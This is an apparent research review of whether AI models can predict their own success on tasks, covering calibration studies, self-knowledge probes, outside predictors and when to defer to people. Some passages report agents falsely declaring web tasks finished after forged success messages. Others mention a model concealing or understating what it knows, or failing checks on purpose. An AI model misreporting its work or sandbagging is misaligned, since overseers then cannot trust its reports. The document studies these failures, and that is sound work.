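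Both before and after the work, all three models' forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast of each model's success rate would have been. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 35% of the time, so always forecasting 35% would give a Brier score of about 0.23, where lower is better. Its own forecasts scored 0.33 before the work and 0.40 after it.

All three models ranked the tasks by likelihood of success slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The first estimate of its chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name that the underlying software used for the setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewing agent estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy solution distracts from what made the task hard.

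The evidence for that pattern is weak. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the AUROC estimates are very imprecise. Claude's 95% interval is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it, and GPT's is 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after. None of the before-and-after differences is statistically significant, and most of these intervals include 0.5, the AUROC expected from guessing. The overconfidence, however, is far too large to be a product of the small sample.

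Estimates made during the work are more cautious but reveal little about whether a run will succeed. Reviewing agents saw the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, going from far too high to too low. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. The decline was about as large on successful runs as on failed ones, and Claude's confidence dropped slightly more on the tasks it solved. Stopping the agent when confidence fell would therefore have stopped good runs along with bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Its average estimate was still 45 points too high.

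This fall in confidence is the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models. A difference in method may explain this. Barkan and colleagues had the working agent judge its own progress as it went, while Kaddour and colleagues showed an unfinished run to a fresh agent, which may have treated the unfinished parts as a worse sign. The models and tasks also differed, so comparing the two studies can't show whether the method was the cause.

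Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. A standard reviewer gave one failed patch, a plausible one-line addition, an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the data further, found that the program would still leave the new field out of its output, and gave the patch a 25% chance. Looking for bugs raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

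The instruction seems to have made GPT more pessimistic but no better at telling working patches from failed ones. It lowered the estimates by 11 points on patches that worked and by 12 on patches that failed. Platt rescaling, which adjusts probabilities using known results, improved GPT's calibration far more. It reduced the expected calibration error of the ordinary review to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search, but left the AUROC at 0.58. Forecasts that discriminate this weakly can be well calibrated only if they stay close to the 35% base rate on most tasks, so they give an engineer little help in deciding which repairs to do herself.

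Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 points on successful ones, while Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Searching for bugs may therefore have helped these models tell failed patches from successful ones, but neither difference is statistically significant.

Consulting several models wouldn't have helped either. Before the work, all three made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed (counting anything above 50% as a yes) in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A preference for their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, and both were overconfident about both sets.

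### When agents can check their work

Agents can judge their own work on long tasks very accurately when the environment gives them feedback on whether it is right. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents wrote advanced mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Their final reports of "solved" or "unsolved" agreed with an independent grader in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten errors were false claims of success. GPT-6 Astra was right in 339 of 341 cases.

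Web pages give agents much weaker evidence of whether they have succeeded. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered how websites responded. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an Amazon order, received a fake message that the request had succeeded, and declared the job finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared nearly every altered run finished, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed, depending on the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared about 65% of their altered runs finished, and more than half of those had failed.

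The forged messages make this test deliberately hard, and declaring a job finished is not the same as giving it a high probability of success. Still, the contrast helps explain why final confidence worked well on research questions and badly on software patches. An agent can check a headmaster's biography against every clue in the question, whereas a patch may pass the agent's own tests but fail the graders'. An agent forecasting in advance has none of this feedback, so good grading on Lean proofs gives little reason to expect good forecasts.

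### Asking about effort

If models give poor answers about their confidence, asking a different question might work better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models rate seven aspects of their work on 38 tasks, ranging from trivia to coding and mathematics. These aspects included confidence, ability and the effort a task required. The researchers reversed the effort scale because higher effort should mean a lower chance of success.

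Effort and ability ratings usually predicted success at least as well as confidence did. On average, the best rating for each model had an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence. This gap slightly overstates the alternatives' advantage, because the best rating was chosen after seeing the results. But effort also had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution of the seven ratings when averaged across models. It worked best on reasoning tasks. Confidence and ability did better on recall questions, which makes sense because remembering a false fact takes no more effort than remembering a true one.

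The models gave these ratings after answering, and most of the tasks called for a single answer, so the main result is about grading answers already given. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran a smaller test in which models considered their effort, ability or confidence before answering and could decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it got 35% of its answers right after considering confidence and 39% after considering effort. GPT-5.2 mini had almost identical results with confidence and effort, and Llama 3.3 did slightly worse with effort. A question about effort is easy to add to a forecast, but this test does not show that it would help an agent facing hours of work.

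### Training agents on outcomes

Forecasts might improve if training rewarded them directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, extended the method that Damani and colleagues used for single answers. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, working in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step it chose an action and stated its confidence, c, that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent made six attempts at each task, and the result of an attempt, Y, was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each step in the attempt then earned a calibration reward of

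1 − (c − Y)²

so a confident first step in an attempt that failed 20 steps later lost reward. Hathidara tried four versions of this reward, with small additions that discouraged extreme confidence or encouraged the estimates to vary.

At the first step, before the agent had any feedback, AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Training the agent only to state confidence in the right format resulted in an AUROC of 0.568. Before training, when the agent always chose its most probable output, it stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step on each of 64 tasks.

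The improvement came from ranking easier tasks above harder ones. An agent can give finding a mug a higher probability of success than heating an egg because tasks like finding a mug usually go better. To tell a successful attempt at heating an egg from a failed one, it needs some idea of how each attempt is going. Hathidara tested this by comparing successes with failures at the same task, and at the first step the trained agents did no better than chance. The comparisons used at most 20 tasks that had both successes and failures, so they could have missed a small effect.

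Before training, the agent could already rank tasks well once it had taken a few steps, with an AUROC of 0.825 for its average confidence over the first three. Training mainly let it do this from the first step. Choosing the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of 35% to 36% after training, no better than the 36% before it. Confidence in single steps became somewhat more useful. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

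Calibration improved much more, with the error falling from 0.42 to below 0.12, but much of that improvement came from the agent learning how often it fails. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that gave 5.7% at every step would have a calibration error near zero.

Hathidara also shows that a test of confidence during a task can easily mislead. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a high step number is a sign of failure. In tests on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained confidence in two of three environments. The first-step result is therefore more convincing.

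TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, was a partial exception, because the trained agent got better at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same game. AUROC for these comparisons rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt. All attempts at a game begin from the same position, so the first-step gain must come from the agent's first move. In a smaller evaluation on ALFWorld, a model twice the size improved by about 0.03 over its untrained version.

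### Do newer models forecast better?

Larger models can look less overconfident simply because they succeed more often. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two small ones on tasks completed by typing commands into a terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates. It then attempted each task 32 times, which gives a much more precise success rate than a single attempt would. The predicted rates below combine these success rates with the overconfidence that Suvarna and colleagues report.

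| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: predicted | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| TBLite: actual | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| TBLite: overconfidence | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted | 77% | 56% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

On TBLite, the three models' forecasts are within nine points of each other, but their success rates differ by as much as 31. GLM-5.2 is less overconfident mostly because it solves more tasks. Its Brier score of 0.21 is about what it would get by forecasting its overall success rate for every task. All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but not enough.

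On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B failed every time. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts did vary between tasks. On another task, it forecast an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. It succeeded more often than the original on both benchmarks but gave lower forecasts, so a model can become less optimistic as it becomes more capable. With only one pair of models, it is hard to know which part of the training caused these changes.

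For the same reason, falling overconfidence on an old benchmark is weak evidence of better self-knowledge. An agent that always predicts an 80% chance of success is 58 points overconfident when it solves 22% of its tasks and perfectly calibrated when it solves 80%, even though it has learned nothing about itself. The rise in AUROC among Claude models on BigCodeBench is stronger evidence, but the newest model in that trend was Sonnet 4.5, and Kaddour and colleagues found no clear pattern across the three later models they tested.

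No published study appears to have tested whether models released since September 2026 can predict, before starting a task, if they will succeed. The closest evidence on recent models is about predicting how long tasks will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then had them do the tasks in separate sessions with no time limit.

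| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median actual time | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Typical error, as a factor | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

These agents overestimated how long their tasks would take, whereas people tend to underestimate. The agents' forecasts did rise roughly in proportion to the actual times, so they could tell long jobs from short ones. In an earlier study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted around an hour and a half for most programming jobs, however long the jobs took. The apparent improvement may come partly from the choice of tasks, because the newer set ranged from exam questions to research projects, which are much easier to tell apart by length than a set of programming jobs.

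## Whether models know themselves or only know which tasks are hard

An agent that can tell long jobs from short ones may know something about itself or may only know about the jobs. Most forecasts of success are ambiguous in the same way. A model may give itself a low chance of answering an obscure trivia question because it doesn't remember the fact, or because the question looks hard for anyone. The estimate can be accurate in both cases, but in the second, another model could have made it too.

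A model has privileged self-knowledge if it knows more about its own success than an outside observer could learn from the same question. The idea comes from philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you know whether you are hungry without having to watch what you do. Models can appear to have privileged self-knowledge when they don't. The same paper discusses an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its own temperature, the setting that controls randomness. But when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. A different model could infer the temperature just as accurately from the prompt and the sentence.

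Researchers therefore have model A predict its own success, have model B predict A's success from the same evidence, and compare their accuracy. A might predict better only because it is the stronger model, so careful studies also have both models predict B's success. A tie is harder to interpret, because B may make up for having no inside information about A by judging difficulty better.

### Predicting one's own behavior

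Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Looking Inward* using predictions of how a model would behave, rather than whether its answers would be right. In a typical question, a model saw the start of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and had to predict the second character of its continuation. If it would have written "Fuji", the right prediction was "u". The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each on 30,000 examples of Llama's behavior. They then tested both on new kinds of prompts, without letting them write out any reasoning.

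Llama predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted it with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

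In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but gave it no new examples of predicting itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behavior.

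Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would say and then reports the second character. That would explain why the advantage is limited. The trained models did no better than a simple guess when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write or the length of a response, presumably because a model can't work out a long output in one internal computation. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior on this task with 76.5% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for Llama itself.

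### Predicting one's own right answers

Kadavath and colleagues had made a similar comparison for correctness, and Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models and found no advantage for self-prediction. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects. When the models saw only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2% accuracy.

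That tie in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a program that always predicted success would have been about as accurate as either model. If neither model beat that program, the comparison can't show which of them had better information about Llama.

When the forecasters also saw the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Qwen scores 83.5% on MMLU and Llama 78.3%, so Qwen more often knows the right answer. Knowing the subject mattered more for checking finished work than having written the answer.

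A tie can also hide a small advantage, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose two models both succeed or both fail on 80 of 100 questions. A perfect predictor of model B's results would then be right about model A 80 times, even if it contained no information about A. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that they agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems.

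To control for the overlap, the researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained two probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. One read the target's own activations as it processed the question, and the other read a different model's activations on the same question. On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The researchers then scored the same trained probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, the probe that read the target's own activations did better in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions.

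The advantage was about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, or mostly 0.015 to 0.035 in AUROC. For Gemma-2-9B on trivia, a gain of 0.034 raised the score from about 0.50, the level of guessing, to about 0.53. These scores are averages over the network's layers, and at the most informative layer the gain was as large as 0.08.

The filter also puts the outside forecaster at a disadvantage. On the questions that remain, the other model is right exactly when the target is wrong, so information in the other model's activations about what it remembers makes predictions about the target worse. The gap is still evidence that activations contain information specific to one model, but it probably overstates how much worse an outside forecaster would do in ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance which questions the models will disagree on.

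In mathematics, there was no advantage even on the disputed problems. This makes sense if the difficulty of a math problem comes mostly from its structure, which any model can detect. Whether a model remembers a particular fact depends more on the text it learned from. Consistent with this explanation, the factual advantage was near zero in the early layers, which mostly process wording, and grew in the deeper layers associated with recalling facts.

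### Solving the problem to find out

Users usually see what a model states rather than its activations, and stated confidence seems to contain even less private information. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then had them try. The researchers looked at pairs of models that gave different replies. If models know their own abilities, Claude should succeed more often than Gemini on problems that Claude says it can solve and Gemini says it can't.

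This was barely true. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the average was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics. Even that small effect can come from differences in overall ability. If a weak model always answers no and a strong one always answers yes, they will look well informed when their results are combined, even though neither can tell one question from another. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on all but one benchmark.

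The exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, because models trained to reason at length often solved the problem when asked only whether they could solve it. The relationship was strongest, at 0.129, when only one model in a pair had this training. It was not statistically significant when both or neither had it.

Whether solving a task before forecasting success on it counts as self-knowledge depends on what the forecast is for. Moran and Whiting exclude it by definition because they want to know whether a model can assess an ability without using it. But a model that has just worked out an answer may well be able to predict its own success, and that prediction is useful however the model made it. Ruling it out on principle would also be awkward, since the best guess is that models predict their own behavior by silently working through the task first.

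Like restarting a failed run, attempting a task before forecasting success is practical only when an attempt uses few resources and does no harm. The attempt produces only an answer, so the model must still judge whether that answer is right. Its forecast then reflects its confidence in a draft it has already written.

Moran and Whiting also compared each model's estimate with two alternatives, a consensus and a text classifier. They asked a representative model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as its estimate. The consensus was the average reply of all the models, each asked once. The text classifier was a simple statistical formula that used features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, including counts of words such as "maybe" and "stuck". The table gives the AUROC of each.

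| Benchmark | Model | Own estimate | Consensus | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| SciCode (scientific programs) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
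| SQuAD (general knowledge) | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The consensus matched or beat the model's own estimate every time, so polling 20 models is a better way to predict whether GPT-4o will solve a competition problem than asking GPT-4o 20 times. The classifier did better than the model on three of the six benchmarks, so the model's own words sometimes contained evidence that its yes-or-no answer left out. However, the test may miss some of what a model knows about itself, because a model could answer yes at both 60% and 95% confidence.

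### Behavior, correctness and hidden signals

Some evidence suggests that models do have inside information about themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations of their decisions help other models predict what they will decide in similar cases. For example, a model might read a description of a patient, say whether the patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model would then predict the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models, the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

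The explanations could also be badly wrong. Between 5% and 15% of them led all five predicting models to the wrong conclusion. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. But it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

Mayne and colleagues' results look better than the results on correctness partly because they tested models' knowledge of their own behavior, as Binder and colleagues did. A model's behavior depends only on the model, but its success also depends on what the right answer is, and a model that knew the right answer would usually have given it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a test that separates the two by giving the model the correct answer to a question and then asking how likely its own answer would be to match. The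 model then only has to predict what it would have said.

Success also varies less between models, so a model's private knowledge of itself can add less to a prediction. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations. In the one that measured how accuracy varied across exam subjects, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a particular model, compared with about 97% on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. When models saw the exam questions and predicted their accuracy by subject, their predictions correlated with their results at 0.43. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's results, at 0.62, and the average of other models' actual results correlated at 0.83.

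But Blandfort and Pawar found almost no private knowledge of behavior either, so the difference between behavior and correctness doesn't explain everything. Across all nine evaluations, models that saw the exact test items predicted their own behavior with an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.28 when the question was about capable AI agents in general. Self-knowledge was not detectably better in the frontier models than in the smaller ones.

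Blandfort and Pawar suggest that how well a model can predict its own behavior depends on the kind of behavior. A model can compute its answer to one short prompt while it processes a question about that prompt, but no single computation represents how often it gives in to pressure across hundreds of situations. This fits the narrow success of Binder and colleagues, and perhaps that of Mayne and colleagues, whose models explained a decision about the case they were given.

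In *Would this change your answer?*, however, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no self-prediction advantage in two 8-billion-parameter models trained to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a response. Each model predicted changes in its own responses no better than the other model did after training on the same data. The models may have been too weak, since Binder and colleagues found almost no self-prediction advantage in GPT-3.5. But Karvonen and colleagues note that other researchers did find an advantage in a similar test, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

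*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) examined the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after they had processed a question but before they wrote anything. A probe trained on trivia predicted whether the answer would be right better than the models' stated confidence did, and it also worked on other sets of factual questions. Information can therefore exist in a model's activations without appearing in its answers, so the small factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found is compatible with Moran and Whiting finding none in the replies they collected. Models do make some use of this information, because a model's probe score correlated strongly with whether it answered "I don't know".

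Long reasoning makes it harder to predict from a model's activations whether it will answer correctly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a simple linear probe on a GPT-OSS model set to reason at length had an AUROC of 0.64, while a more flexible probe reached 0.76. Neither result shows that the model has private information about its own abilities, since activations can also represent how hard a question would be for anyone.

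### How well an outsider can predict success

An outside predictor is a separate model or classifier that estimates whether a given system will succeed. Xiao and colleagues built one by training Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. Although it was far smaller than Llama3-70B, it predicted which of Llama's MMLU answers were correct better than Llama's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. It was also better calibrated than the confidence of Qwen3-32B, a model whose answers were not in its training data. The comparison favors the predictor because it was trained on thousands of past results, which the models judging themselves did not have, but developers can easily provide a predictor with such results.

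For coding agents, the problem description alone can help predict success. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) adapts a method from educational testing that gives each task a difficulty and each agent an ability, then estimates success from the two. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites a predictor of this type with an AUROC of 0.841 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A version that used only the problem statement reached 0.786. On SWE-bench Pro, with different agents and tasks, agents' advance forecasts of their own success had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64.

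*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that AUROC scores like these can stay high even when the difficulty estimates are useless, because a predictor can score well on a test that mixes strong and weak agents just by telling the agents apart. Its own estimates ranked tasks reliably within familiar benchmarks but transferred poorly to new ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tried a simpler predictor, based on the problem's text and the software project's name. Its AUROC was only about 0.6, no better than that of the agents' own predictions.

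A model's past results on the same task, when they exist, are more useful. In a collection of 6,727 runs by 17 models, the failure rate in a model's other attempts at the same task predicted a run's outcome with an AUROC of 0.894. Adding information from the complete run raised this only to 0.923.

That kind of record can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that solved one repair task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only those rates has an AUROC of 0.9 across the 20 runs but exactly 0.5, or chance, within either task. Early in a run, monitors of the agent's actions and probes of its activations did little or no better, with within-task AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping bad runs early would have required roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The agents that Hathidara trained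 had much the same limit.

Forecasts are most often used to decide which tasks to give an agent. For this purpose, an outside predictor with a good record of similar work can often give an estimate as good as the agent's own or better, so developers could use one without training the agent to assess itself.

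## The case for self-knowledge: honest uncertainty and handing over in time

A coding agent that could pick out the repairs it would botch could leave them to an engineer. The general argument for capability self-knowledge has four premises:

1. The system can tell the tasks it will probably fail from those it will probably complete.
2. It reports this truthfully.
3. It acts on it, by abstaining or by deferral, which means passing the task to a person or another system.
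4. Whoever takes over does better.

If all four hold, the system makes fewer mistakes than it would by attempting everything, and people still get most of its useful work. Some uses need only three. For example, a person who reads an honest estimate of 40% can take the job back even if the system would have gone ahead, and a system that declines a job doesn't need to state a probability.

### When a task is worth attempting

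Suppose a success is worth r, a failure costs c, and handing the task over is worth zero. If the chance of success is p, then

expected value of attempting = p·r − (1 − p)·c

This is above zero when p·r + p·c > c, so the system should attempt the task only if

p > c / (r + c)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, which depends only on the ratio of c to r. The exam rule from Kalai and colleagues is the case where r = 1 and c is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the engineer's tests will catch a bad patch, a failure might do a quarter as much harm as a success does good, and the agent should try anything with a chance of success above 20%. If a mistake could delete a customer's records and do 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 99%.

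The rule depends on calibrated estimates. If r is 1 and c is 5, the threshold is 83%. An agent that assigns a 90% chance of success to tasks it completes only 60% of the time will attempt them all and lose 1.4 per task on average.

### How good the filter has to be

An agent with a threshold sorts its tasks into those it attempts and those it hands over. Let f be the share of all tasks that it would complete if it tried. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of those tasks that it does attempt. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of the tasks it would fail that it attempts anyway. Among the tasks it attempts,

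share that succeed = f·TPR / (f·TPR + (1 − f)·FPR)

Take 100 tasks, 60 of which the agent can do, with r = 1 and c = 5 again.

| | Attempt everything | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| FPR | 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Successes | 60 | 48 | 30 |
| Failures | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 60% | 80% | 94% |
| Total value | −140 | −12 | +20 |

The loose filter prevents 28 of the 40 failures but still does worse than an agent that hands over every task, which would score zero. A filter scores above zero only if the share of attempts that succeed exceeds the action threshold, which is 83% here. The strict filter hands over half the tasks the agent could have done, but this is worthwhile under this scoring because loosening the filter would add 18 successes and 10 failures, lowering the score by 32.

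If a failure cost only 0.5, the order would change. Attempting everything would earn 40, the loose filter 42 and the strict filter 29.

The mix of tasks also matters. If the agent could do only 30 of the 100 tasks, the strict filter would let through 15 successes and an average of 3.5 failures, for a net loss of 2.5. This would happen even though the agent was just as good as before at telling the tasks it can do from those it can't. A cutoff chosen on easy work can therefore lose money on harder work.

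Both filters in the table separate successes from failures much better than coding agents have done before starting a job. Joining the two points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.8, whereas the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64. Suppose an agent has an AUROC of 0.62 and its estimates for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that lets through 5% of the failures then lets through only about 11% of the successes. On the 60 feasible and 40 infeasible tasks, the agent would have about seven successes and two failures, for a loss of about 3. When mistakes do this much damage, an agent with such weak forecasts should hand over nearly everything. Forecasts have been better for short questions. The largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia before it answered.

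### What developers want models to say

In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, change what the user does. The model should be more explicit when it is less sure or when a wrong answer could do more harm. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

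1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The ranking has the same structure as the action threshold, with "no answer" at zero, but it doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose the five outcomes were worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2. A model would then do best to say "I don't know" below 38% confidence, hedge between 38% and 88%, and answer without hedging above that. Other values that fit the same ranking would move both cutoffs.

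Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets the standard that Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also objects to needless caveats and to vague answers given only to avoid controversy. OpenAI illustrates the balance with a user who shares a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model shouldn't guess ibuprofen or just reply "I can't answer that." It should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medication.

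OpenAI wants models to use phrases such as "I think" by default and to give percentages only when asked. This makes conversation natural, but a user whose action threshold is 83% can't tell whether "I think" means 60% or 90%.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude, although it uses the constitution in training.

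### Users who don't listen and models that don't tell

Honest uncertainty doesn't help a user who ignores it. If she acts on every answer regardless of the stated confidence, she gets the same result as attempting everything, a loss of 140 in the example. OpenAI's rule covers uncertainty that should influence the user as well as uncertainty that would, so the model should still state its uncertainty even if she will ignore it.

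When mistakes could be serious, it would be safer for software to hold back any work below the confidence threshold until a person approves it. The user should still help set that threshold, because she can usually judge the consequences of a mistake better than the model can. An answer that is 60% likely to be right is good enough for someone writing a pub quiz but not for someone checking a drug dose.

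Users can also have a good reason to ignore warnings. If a model hedges as often on its right answers as on its wrong ones, the hedges don't help users decide which answers to check.

A harder case is a model that has information about its limits but doesn't report it, which can happen without any intent to hide it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that models stated with the probabilities they gave to the answer options. Stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal activations contained more information about confidence than either measure.

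Developers sometimes want a model to claim ignorance, and such a claim reveals nothing about what the model knows. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the rule against lying is a default that explicit instructions can override, and it has an exception for hazardous information. In one example, a user describes how to mix three chemicals that make a weapon and asks whether the mixture has any known use. OpenAI's example of a good reply is that the model isn't aware of one.

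Anthropic is stricter. Claude should basically never lie, and if it decides to help with only part of a task, it should say so, though it need not explain why. It must not give a deliberately worse answer while implying it's the best it can do.

People can detect exaggerated confidence by comparing a system's predictions with its results. If it predicts a 95% chance of success and succeeds 60% of the time, the gap will be visible whether the cause is ignorance or concealment. Understated confidence is harder to detect because a task that the system declines has no outcome. One remedy is to make the system attempt a random sample of the tasks it would decline, in a setting where failure does no harm, although this won't work if the system fails them on purpose.

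### Does low confidence make a model stop?

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether models act on their confidence. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, recorded the probability it gave to each choice it made, and rescaled those probabilities to improve calibration. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option of not answering.

GPT-4o abstained more often when its original confidence was low, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Its confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, subject or how easy the relevant facts were to look up.

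To find out whether confidence was the cause, the researchers changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google:

1. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 on which it did so only weakly. It had answered all 50 correctly.
2. They averaged its activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other.
3. They added or subtracted the resulting pattern while the model processed 500 new questions.

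The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions when the researchers pushed it as far as they could towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it the other way. Its accuracy on the questions it answered differed much less, at 59.2% and 53.7%. They could therefore make the model far more willing to answer without giving it new knowledge.

The experiment shows that a pattern inside the model controls abstention, but that pattern may not represent confidence alone. Because the researchers chose the questions by comparing the model's preference for an answer with its preference for abstaining, the pattern could partly represent "don't pick option five". Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the behavior it is supposed to explain.

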